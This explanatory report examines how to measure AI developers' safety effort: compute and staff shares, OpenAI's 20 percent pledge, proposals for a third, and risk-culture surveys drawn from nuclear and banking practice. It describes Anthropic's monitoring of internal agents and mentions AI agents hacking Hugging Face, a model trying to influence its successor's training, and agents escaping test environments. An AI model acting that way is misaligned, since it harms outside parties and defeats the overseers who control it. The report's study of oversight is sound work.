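# Measuring Safety Resources and Risk Culture in AI Developers

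## What is being measured, and for whom

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers say they take the dangers of these models seriously, and boards, regulators and the public want figures that test this claim. Possible measures range from the number of people who work on safety to the number of things that have gone wrong. Such measurement is still new. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released figures on how much AI now contributes to building new AI, how closely people oversee it and how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic explained in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it released the figures because outsiders cannot otherwise see what happens inside such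 companies. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, counted them among the most detailed that any leading company had made public.

### Staff, money and computing power

A developer's resources are people, money and compute, which means the specialised chips that run models and the hours they run for. The developer spends most of the money on the other two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published by a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) use for training, inference and research. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, either to answer customers or to do work inside the company. Research is the many smaller experiments that developers use to decide how to do the next training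 run.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish a finer breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In their made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers, and 2 percent for customer use that later feeds back into training. It uses 4 percent for classifiers that detect misuse and 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities, and the remaining 7 percent sits idle.

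*Capability work* is meant to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. For example, a researcher might try ten mixtures of training text to find out which one produces the model that programs best. *Safety work* is meant to reduce the harm that models may cause. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intended), evaluation and safeguards. One example is testing, before release, whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon.

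*Control work* is the part of safety work that limits what a model could do if its aims were wrong, mainly through monitoring and containment. Anthropic's internal monitoring is a good example. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform. One monitor screens every action before it happens, and another system reviews the records afterwards. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the first monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about 20,000 actions. The later review flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers.

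*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring uses. The overhead is relative to the compute used by the monitored activity, not the company's total. If that activity used half of a company's compute, a 20 percent overhead would add 10 percent to the total.

The *safety share* is safety work divided by a stated total, counted in staff, money or compute. It depends heavily on which total is used. Anthropic put about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development into safety work during one week of July 2026. For the research that AI itself carried out that same week, the figure was about 12 percent. Dean and Larsen's invented company also has several possible safety shares. If all of its research with little effect on capabilities is safety research, safety takes about 6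 percent of research compute (4 parts in 68). Safety takes 8 percent of all compute if the misuse classifiers also count as safety work, and a little under 9 percent if the idle chips are then left out of the total.

The choice of unit also matters. Some safety research needs skilled people far more than it needs chips, which is one reason Anthropic treats its compute figure as an imperfect guide to its safety effort. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards late in 2026. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run models. Such a move immediately raises safety's share of staff but may not change its share of compute. Outsiders who publish estimates of safety headcount face the same choices with less information.

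### From inputs to outcomes

*Inputs* are the resources a developer puts in: people, budget and compute. *Processes* are what the organisation does with them, such as running an evaluation, securing a model against theft or holding back a release. *Outcomes* are what then happens in the world or in a test. An *input indicator* therefore measures effort, and the safety share is the obvious example. An *outcome indicator* measures what happened, such as the number of incidents or of safeguards that failed when somebody tried to break them.

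Most of what developers have promised in public concerns processes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared what twelve developers promised in their written safety policies, not what they did in practice. All twelve policies included safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Nine named conditions for stopping a model's release, and eight named conditions for stopping its development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, though tests that miss much of what a model can do will pass models that should have been caught.

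Whether people keep such promises when they are busy depends on *risk culture*, the shared habits and expectations that shape how people in an organisation notice, report and act on risk. It does not fit neatly on the chain because it is neither a resource anyone can buy nor a procedure, but it affects how well every procedure works. Suppose an engineer sees an odd result in a monitoring log the day before a launch. The written process may require her to report it, but risk culture influences whether she does and whether her manager welcomes the report.

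Nobody can observe a habit directly, so people measure culture by its traces. *Safety climate*, the measurable surface of culture, is what staff say in surveys about how much their organisation puts safety first. A *self-assessment* is an organisation's own structured judgement of its risk management and culture. Outsiders with no access to staff have to rely on documents, which provide little evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10 percent for risk culture, because the only sign of it in the company's published policy was a plan to update its safety measures over time. That grade may be fair for the document, but it is weak evidence of how the company's engineers and managers behave.

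A number's place on the chain can also be less clear than it looks. Anthropic's rate of one blocked action in 47,000 is an outcome of its control work. If the rate doubled next year, the agents might be misbehaving twice as often, or the monitor might be catching twice the share of misbehavior, and a reader could not tell which from the rate alone.

### Before the harm and after it

Safety engineers also distinguish *leading indicators*, which change before harm occurs, from *lagging indicators*, which change after it. Input indicators are leading, if they indicate anything. For example, a cut in monitoring staff comes before the problems those staff would have caught. Outcome indicators can be either. A count of serious incidents is lagging, but a safeguard's failure in a test can serve as a warning because nobody has yet been harmed.

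On space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster of 1986, hot gas had eroded the seals in the booster rockets. Despite this warning, NASA treated the shuttle's safe returns as reassuring. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, objected that the seals were not behaving as their designers expected, and that the fact that the damage had not yet caused a catastrophe was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage to argue that developers of dangerous AI need to understand their systems and cannot rely on a clean safety record.

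For the gravest harms, a clean record provides little information. Wasil and colleagues note that American reactor designs must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, which no operator can confirm by waiting. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this standard would average one such event per century. A fleet of the same size with ten times the risk would still have a better than one-in-three chance of going a decade without one.

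Industries in this position ask for a *safety case* as well as a record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the practice to AI, holds that a safety case needs attention throughout a system's life, not only at launch.

### Who wants the figures

Executives need these measurements to decide where the next hundred engineers go and whether a model is ready to train. They can usually get any internal number they ask for, but the people who supply the numbers also want headcount, which gives them a reason to skew what they report.

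The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, approves strategy and large financial commitments, and oversees how management handles the main risks. Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year. They learn about the company, and so judge management, largely from papers and presentations that management prepares. When a director sees the safety share on a slide, executives or people who report to them have chosen both its numerator and its denominator. The usual remedy is *assurance*, which means checking by people who are independent of those they check. Public disclosure may help too. Dean and Larsen expect that if a false compute report carried real legal liability, chief executives and boards would start verifying the numbers to protect themselves.

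Regulators decide what to permit, inspect or stop, and the figures they need depend on their powers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who weighs the risk of catastrophe against lost service to customers and delayed capabilities. That regulator needs figures on inputs, including how much extra safety compute there is and where it comes from, because taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not.

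A regulator who can halt a model only in an emergency needs evidence of the immediate risk from that model. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a draft federal bill that, by his account, Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the bill, the American government could stop a training run only by proving an imminent risk to a court, with a specific account of how and when the model could cause catastrophe. The order would lapse after 45 days. Showing the court that a developer spends a low share of its resources on safety would be close to useless, because that doesn't establish how or when a particular model could cause catastrophe.

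Actual American regulators have less than either. The federal government has cancelled its requirement that developers share safety test results with it. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that leading developers signed a voluntary 308-word pact at the White House in September 2026, calling on them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. California's Senate Bill 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories.

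Investors want to know whether caution costs them money or protects it. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the market valued the company at 2 trillion dollars on the first day and at around 1.3 trillion once trading had settled. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that early training of the next model would start six weeks late, and wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A shareholder could see this as a loss or as a short delay that avoids a much longer stoppage after an accident, and she could not work out which from the safety share.

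Staff use such figures to decide whether to join, stay, object or leave. This gives them leverage if, as Wiblin thinks, companies fear losing the people they most need to hire and keep. Staff also supply much of the evidence. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". If colleagues drew the same conclusion, their answers to the next safety survey would be less reliable.

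The public has the least access and bears much of the risk. It can act on the figures only indirectly, by supporting or opposing laws and by choosing what to buy. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually, reports to the public on how the company has performed against its charter. But Anthropic wrote the report itself, except for a closing commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help hold it to its mission. There is not yet a common method for comparing developers' figures.

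### Three views of what to measure

Some people want developers to commit in advance to spending a fixed share of their resources on safety work, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. They reason that safety work loses out under commercial pressure unless developers set aside resources for it beforehand.

Others think culture should be measured, because resources and rules achieve little in an organisation whose habits are wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, made this case against the company. In his view, it fixes problems only once they emerge.

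One view is that developers should be judged by results. On this view, their effort and attitude are their own business, but they must show everyone else that their systems are safe enough. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set risk limits, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major security risk, and that developers show they stay below them.

People can hold more than one of these views, and Wasil and colleagues accept safety culture as one kind of evidence in a developer's case. The views differ on questions of fact. A fixed share means little unless someone can count safety work separately from capability work, which is hard when one experiment serves both. Even if the share can be counted well, it is worth demanding only if developers with larger shares turn out to be safer. The case for culture depends on whether surveys and self-assessments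 detect danger before an accident or only record what staff think is prudent to say. The case for results depends on whether anyone can demonstrate safety from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. All of these measures reach a board through the management they are supposed to help judge, so it matters who checks the figures before the board sees them.

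## The case for committing a fixed share of resources to safety

Developers decide many times a year which teams get new chips and hires. A product team can promise revenue, while a safety team can usually promise only to make something bad less likely, and nobody may ever find out whether it did. Supporters of a fixed share therefore want the company to settle the division before anyone knows which launch will be competing for the chips.

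A board can see a cut in safety resources before any harm occurs, while the worst accidents are too rare to warn it. This is one reason to fix resources rather than the results they are meant to produce. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) also argue that being unprepared for the largest risks would be far worse than preparing too early. They doubt that the hard problems, such as overseeing a model that can produce false but convincing work, will go away as models grow. If growth did solve these problems, a developer could reasonably wait.

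A percentage also makes it possible to compare a small company with a large one, or this year with last year, if everyone counts the same way. For a long time there were no figures to compare. In April 2025, CBS News asked several AI companies what share of their compute they used for safety research, and none gave a number.

Supporters also expect a public number to be hard to abandon, because a journalist, an employee or a senator can ask whether a company has spent the promised 20 percent, while nobody can show that it has stopped "taking safety seriously". OpenAI's experience is the best available test of this expectation.

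### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI said it needed a lot of compute because it planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to do the rest of the alignment research. The announcement does not explain why OpenAI chose 20 percent. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

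OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work said that its compute came out of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could apply for extra capacity, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. Most of the sources thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. One source said the problem had existed from the start.

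Supporters of a fixed share predict that roughly this will happen without one. OpenAI had announced a percentage, but by these accounts it never set the chips aside, so the team kept competing for them every quarter.

The evidence has limits. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, although Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The reported shortfall concerned one team of about 25 people, whereas OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute. Only ten months of the four years had passed, and one source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth, in which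 case OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise.

Even so, the number gave outsiders a specific commitment to ask about. Five American senators wrote to Altman in the summer of 2024, and their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honor it (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). A day later, Altman described the pledge in a post as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

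Altman presented this as what the company had said the previous July, but the terms had changed. The original promise was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described its safety work on current products as additional. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include all of that product work, which would make the target much easier to meet. But the new version also dropped the words "secured to date". If Altman meant all the compute OpenAI would ever own, the promise had become much larger. Outsiders could not tell which change mattered more.

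So the public number seems to have been hard to drop but easy to reword. Promises to pause have held up worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, but its grades rest largely on the companies' own policies and disclosures. Reserving a share of resources for safety costs less than stopping work, so a developer might keep that commitment for longer, though a rival that spends less on safety would still put pressure on the developer.

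### Twenty percent of what?

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and reserves 20 of them for safety for four years. If its capacity doesn't grow, safety gets 80 of the 400 unit-years it uses (a unit-year is one unit running for one year), or 20 percent. If capacity triples every year, safety still gets 80 unit-years, but the company uses 4,000, so safety's share is 2 percent over the whole period and less than 1 percent in the fourth year.

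The table applies this growth to the three readings Kahn's source described and to a promise of 20 percent of whatever the company has at the time.

| What the developer promises | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Company's capacity* | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
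| 1 unit a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of current capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous promise is worth 40 times the least generous, yet a company could advertise any of them as "20 percent". Tripling is a plausible assumption. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, capacity would quadruple each year if prices held steady, and the 20 reserved units would be a little under 1 percent of four years' use.

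A fixed amount has some advantages. It gives researchers a supply they can plan around, and in the first year it is a fifth of everything the company has. A team of 25 might also struggle to use 540 units well in the fourth year. But a company that intends to commit a fixed amount should say so. For outsiders to hold a developer to its pledge, the pledge would need to specify the total and whether it grows, set a minimum for every year or quarter, and list the kinds of work that count.

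Gifts and staff transfers raise the same difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed 25 billion dollars, but that sum covers health as well as the risks of AI. The commitment also doesn't change how the company divides its own budget or specify how much safety work will receive in a given year. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Security counts as safety work if it stops someone from stealing a dangerous model. Reliability mostly means keeping the service running, which customers would want anyway.

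Moving experienced engineers from product work to safety can make a large difference immediately, because they start at once and the company gives up product work to free them. But the move does not commit the company to anything in the future. In a company with 3,000 technical staff, 150 people are 5 percent. If the technical staff doubles and the safety teams do not grow, that share falls to 2.5 percent without the company breaking any commitment.

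### The call for one third

The best-known proposal for a lasting share came in October 2023 from a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), asked large technology companies and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The version published in *Science* in May 2024 kept the fraction and tied it to a list of research problems. Some of these are plainly safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Others are broader, such as reducing bias and making models behave predictably in new situations. Any customer would pay for that predictability. A developer could therefore reach one third more easily than the term "AI safety" suggests.

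In a joint statement that year, scientists from China and the West similarly called on leading developers to make a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" to safety, and on governments to support academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

Bengio and colleagues give two grounds for committing a third of resources to safety, the stakes and rough parity with what companies and funders spend on capabilities. They also cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, which supports a large increase, though publications are a poor guide to budgets. Parity implies one third only if another third goes to work that is neither safety nor capability. If capability work gets the other two thirds, it gets twice as much as safety. According to The Logic,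 Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would have meant half for safety. One third seems to be a figure that two dozen signatories could accept rather than one that anyone calculated.

Hinton later applied the fraction to computing power, telling CBS News in 2025 that companies should give safety research "like a third" of it. This is a different demand, because a developer could spend a third of its research money on safety salaries and still use nearly all its compute for other things.

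Hinton also doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside roughly a third of their computing resources for safety testing. In a June 2024 interview reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), he said it might be feasible if every company had to: "It would be equally difficult for all of them". A developer that is the only one to give up a third of its compute may fall behind, and its investors and staff will notice. If all its competitors have to do the same, their relative positions need not change much. The argument is weaker across borders, where one government's rule does not bind another country's companies.

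### Legal minimums

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed minimum shares of compute as one of several ways to do this. The suggested law would require each developer to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building more capable models. The minimums are meant to support safety research and also to slow capability work, which was not an aim of OpenAI's pledge.

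The group would start the safety minimum at around 5 percent, not 25, and raise it once the research seemed to be making models safer. A 5 percent minimum would do little damage if companies quietly used all of it for capability work. By default, developers would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on this compute, so a company that used it to develop a better training method would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, rather than judge whether each experiment was really about safety.

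If safety research is to be published, researchers may avoid running experiments on the company's newest code for fear of leaking it, which could leave them studying systems that nobody uses any more. The group also expects publication to let some capability gains through. In its forecasts, the 25 percent of compute spent on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly, which doubles the effective capability effort.

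The main argument for compute shares is that an auditor can verify them. A second argument is that a common percentage is harder for a government to abuse. An official who wanted to punish a disfavored company could rely on an expert's judgment of its risk, and nobody could prove that the judgment was biased. A record of how the company used its chips would be harder to misuse in this way.

### Is any fixed figure arbitrary?

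Critics can point out that the proposals range from 5 to 50 percent and that none comes with a calculation. A share chosen this way might be too high and waste chips that could have served customers, or it might be far too low and let a company claim it had done its duty.

People who disagree about the right share for safety can still agree that the current share should rise. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in the one week it has reported. Someone who thinks the right figure is 15 percent and someone who thinks it is 33 percent would both want an increase, and they could argue later about how large it should be. AI Futures Project's plan to start low and adjust is similar. This argument depends on more resources making a developer safer, which is a separate question.

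It is also possible to derive a figure from stated premises. Gan starts with a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the model, the value customers get rises with the square root of their compute, so each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Suppose a regulator leaves capability research alone and lets customers lose 11.5 percent of that value during a period of rapid progress. Their new share *i* then has to satisfy

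√(*i* / 45) = 1 − 0.115

which gives about 35 percent. Safety gets what they give up, and its share rises from 5 to just under 15 percent.

The same formula can be applied to the better-known figures of 20 percent and a third. If safety took 20 percent of all compute, customers would lose about 18 percent of the value of their service, and if it took a third, they would lose about 39 percent. Gan also assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from watching models already in use, and that dedicated compute has diminishing returns for the other half. On those assumptions, raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it from 5 percent to a third speeds up learning by about 80 percent.

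The starting shares, the square roots and the loss customers should bear are all assumptions, so this argument doesn't show that 15 percent is correct. But a critic who thinks one of them is wrong can change it and recalculate the share, which isn't possible with a figure justified only by "the stakes".

It is less clear whether the share should stay constant. In Gan's model, a developer should generally spend more on safety early, relative to what it gives customers, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. AI Futures Project objects that when a constant percentage slows capability research, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A percentage also gives no guidance when a company catches its model trying to influence its successor's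 training. The company should then withdraw the model, whatever it is spending on safety. For these reasons, the group would prefer to limit each company's assessed risk, if competent assessors existed.

IFP, a policy think tank, proposes moving resources only when they are needed. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to shift compute and talent to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Spending would follow the danger more closely than a fixed share can. But someone has to notice in time that a company has reached a threshold, and safety research that takes three years is not much use if it starts only then.

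The disadvantages of a constant share may also be smaller than these objections suggest. Gan compares a regulator who must set the share before knowing how safety research works with one who already knows. In the cases tested, the uninformed regulator does almost as well, except where safety work also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project accepts that limits on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to fund long-run alignment research. A minimum share would pay for some of that research even in years when every model passed its assessment.

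## The case for measuring risk culture

Reserving compute and staff for safety lets people look for problems, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will act on what they find. Advocates of measuring risk culture think organisations usually fail at this later stage, and that a budget figure would not reveal the failure.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines a series of disasters and argues that people inside the organisations often knew about the danger beforehand. One of its cases is Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that collapsed in 2023. The bank's risk department tested how it would cope with higher interest rates and found that its bonds were vulnerable. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank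 had a risk department that ran the right test, but a count of risk staff would not have shown whether anyone acted on the result.

Warnings can also get lost without anyone deciding to ignore them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the methods of older industries to AI, points out that managers at every level have an incentive to report good news. Suppose bad news has to pass through four managers, each of whom passes on 70 percent of what they hear. About 24 percent of it then reaches the chief executive. All four managers may be honest and leave out only what seems minor, but the chief executive will still think the company is safer than it is.

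Supporters extend the argument from budgets to rules. In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a summary of his 2023 preprint on building a culture of safety for AI, the researcher David Manheim warns that most safety measures become box-ticking if people don't care about safety. Emissions rules and tests, for example, did not stop some carmakers from cheating. On this view, a board should want to know about a developer's culture before relying on its safety budget or written policies.

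### From Chernobyl to the banks

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear power, introduced the term in their report on the accident that year. Soviet experts had blamed the accident almost entirely on the plant's operators, and the report gave this explanation prominence.

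In 1992, with more information, the IAEA's advisers put more of the blame on the reactor's design and the system around it. Under some conditions, inserting the rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected the rods or made sure operators elsewhere understood the danger. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in this type of reactor, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident.

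The operators still made serious mistakes. When they could not bring the reactor to the power level the test required, they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at less than a third of that level. But the advisers concluded that safety culture was deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among designers and regulators.

A survey of the control room at Chernobyl would have missed much of this, because the operators could not report a flaw that nobody had explained to them. A survey at Ignalina might have found people who had reported the flaw and never heard back. AI developers therefore have a reason to survey the people who design training runs and approve releases, as well as the safety team.

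The same group of advisers had defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The advisers expected every organisation to say it already worked this way, so they also described signs that an assessor should be able to see. Some of these signs concern resources, such as having enough experienced staff to do the work without undue haste. A low safety share could therefore also count against a developer's culture.

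The advisers look mostly for evidence outside the budget. They ask whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether managers and colleagues respect someone who takes safety seriously. They want bonuses to depend on more than output, and they want managers to discipline gross negligence without punishing errors in a way that teaches people to hide them. They intended their questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

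The loss of the space shuttle Columbia brought the idea to a much wider audience. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing to judge the damage, but managers did not pursue them. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and the shuttles had returned safely. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

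The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded later that year that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. During the flight, worried engineers had in effect needed to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule in spaceflight is to prove that it is safe. NASA had also taken comfort from earlier safe flights, as it had with Challenger's eroded seals 17 years before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this habit the "normalization of deviance" in her study of Challenger.

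Bank supervisors took up the idea after the financial crisis of 2008, usually under the name "risk culture". In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published guidance on how supervisors should assess it. The guidance groups the signs of a sound culture under tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. These are close to the IAEA's concerns, but a bank has to take risks to earn money, whereas the operator of a nuclear power station aims for no core damage at all. A bank's supervisor therefore looks at whether staff stay within the limits that the bank's board has set. An AI developer resembles both, because it can accept that a model will sometimes give a customer a wrong answer, but not that the model will help someone make a biological weapon.

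In 2017 an Australian government agency took Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest and most profitable companies, to court for failing to report tens of thousands of large cash transactions on time. The regulator APRA appointed a panel to find out how a successful bank had let such problems grow, in one of the most detailed public inquiries into a bank's culture. The panel reported in 2018 that financial success had made people at the bank less alert, especially to risks that did not show up in its financial results. It also found that staff and managers were slow to fix known problems, and that a collegial style made it harder for them to challenge one another.

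APRA responded by immediately adding 1 billion Australian dollars to the capital that Commonwealth Bank had to hold, and it asked other financial institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings. The case is a warning for any fast-growing company, because the bank's directors could not have seen the problem from its profits.

### Turning answers into a score

An assessor of risk culture looks for habits that people may never have written down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection Manual* describes norms as the usually unwritten rules that establish "how we do things around here". These norms may differ from official policy. For example, a developer's policy might let any engineer delay a launch, even though everyone there knows that the last person who tried lost a promotion.

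The assessor first chooses which dimensions of culture to measure. Nuclear organisations can use a common model. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reported that the IAEA offers this model to everyone who works with radiation so that they can set goals and measure progress. An AI developer could begin with the four dimensions in the table. The survey statements are examples, and staff would rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

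| Dimension | Possible survey statement | Records that could confirm or contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | "My manager would delay a launch over an unresolved safety concern." | Minutes of launch decisions |
| Speaking up | "I could oppose a release without harming my career." | Later promotions and departures of people who objected |
| Response to bad news | "When I report a safety problem, I hear what happened next." | Time between a report and a reply |
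| Incentives | "Finding a serious flaw before launch helps a person's chances of promotion." | Performance reviews and bonus decisions |

The wording of survey statements greatly affects the answers. "Our leaders take safety and security seriously" covers two topics at once and encourages polite agreement. Someone who thinks the company protects its models from theft but rushes its testing has no good way to answer. Statements about particular events are better because people can compare them with something they have seen. A survey at an AI company also needs to explain "safety", since one employee may think of stopping a chatbot from insulting customers and another of an agent escaping from its test environment. A small trial with staff from several teams will reveal most of these misunderstandings before the real survey.

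People also have to believe that their answers can't harm them. A company can remove names, have an outside firm hold the responses and refuse to publish results for very small teams. Even then, the published scores can reveal a withheld one. Suppose a department of 24 averages 3.5, and the company publishes that figure along with the scores of two teams of ten, which average 3.9 and 3.7, but withholds the score of the remaining team of four. Anyone can calculate that the four averaged 2.0, and their manager will have a good idea who gave low scores. To prevent this, the company has to withhold another figure or combine the small team with a larger one.

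Next, the assessor checks whether a team's members agree closely enough for their average to mean anything. Culture is shared by definition, so a team whose members have had opposite experiences may not have one culture to measure. A common index compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random ticking would produce. For one statement on a five-point scale, it is

*r* = 1 − *s*² / 2

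where *s*² is the variance of the team's answers and 2 is the variance of random answers spread evenly over the five points. Perfect agreement gives 1. Analysts often ask for at least 0.7, though this is a convention and nothing special happens at that value.

Suppose a team of 20 averages 2.1 on the statement about opposing a release. If 18 people answered 2 and two answered 3, the variance is about 0.09 and the index about 0.95, so the team shares an unfavourable view. But the team would also average 2.1 if 14 people answered 1, one answered 3 and five answered 5. The variance would then be about 3.1, which is more than random answers would give, and the index would fall below zero. The five who answered 5 might be senior staff, or they might work on a project with a better manager. An assessor should find out why their answers differ before treating 2.1 as the team's score.

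### Why the company average is not enough

Now suppose that the 20 people are a company's evaluation team, who test new models for dangerous abilities, and that all of them answered 2 or 3. The company's other 480 employees average 4.2. The company average is

(480 × 4.2 + 20 × 2.1) / 500 ≈ 4.12

A company-wide average can hide a sharp fall in one team's score. If every team at a 500-person company averaged 4.2 out of 5 last year, and the 20-person evaluation team has since fallen to 2.1 while the others have not changed, the company's score is still 4.12. A director who sees only that figure will probably be pleased. If the other 480 employees had meanwhile risen to 4.3, the company's score would have increased to 4.21. Because the average counts every employee equally, the evaluation team has only 4 percent of the weight, although it is likely to know first if a model can do something alarming.

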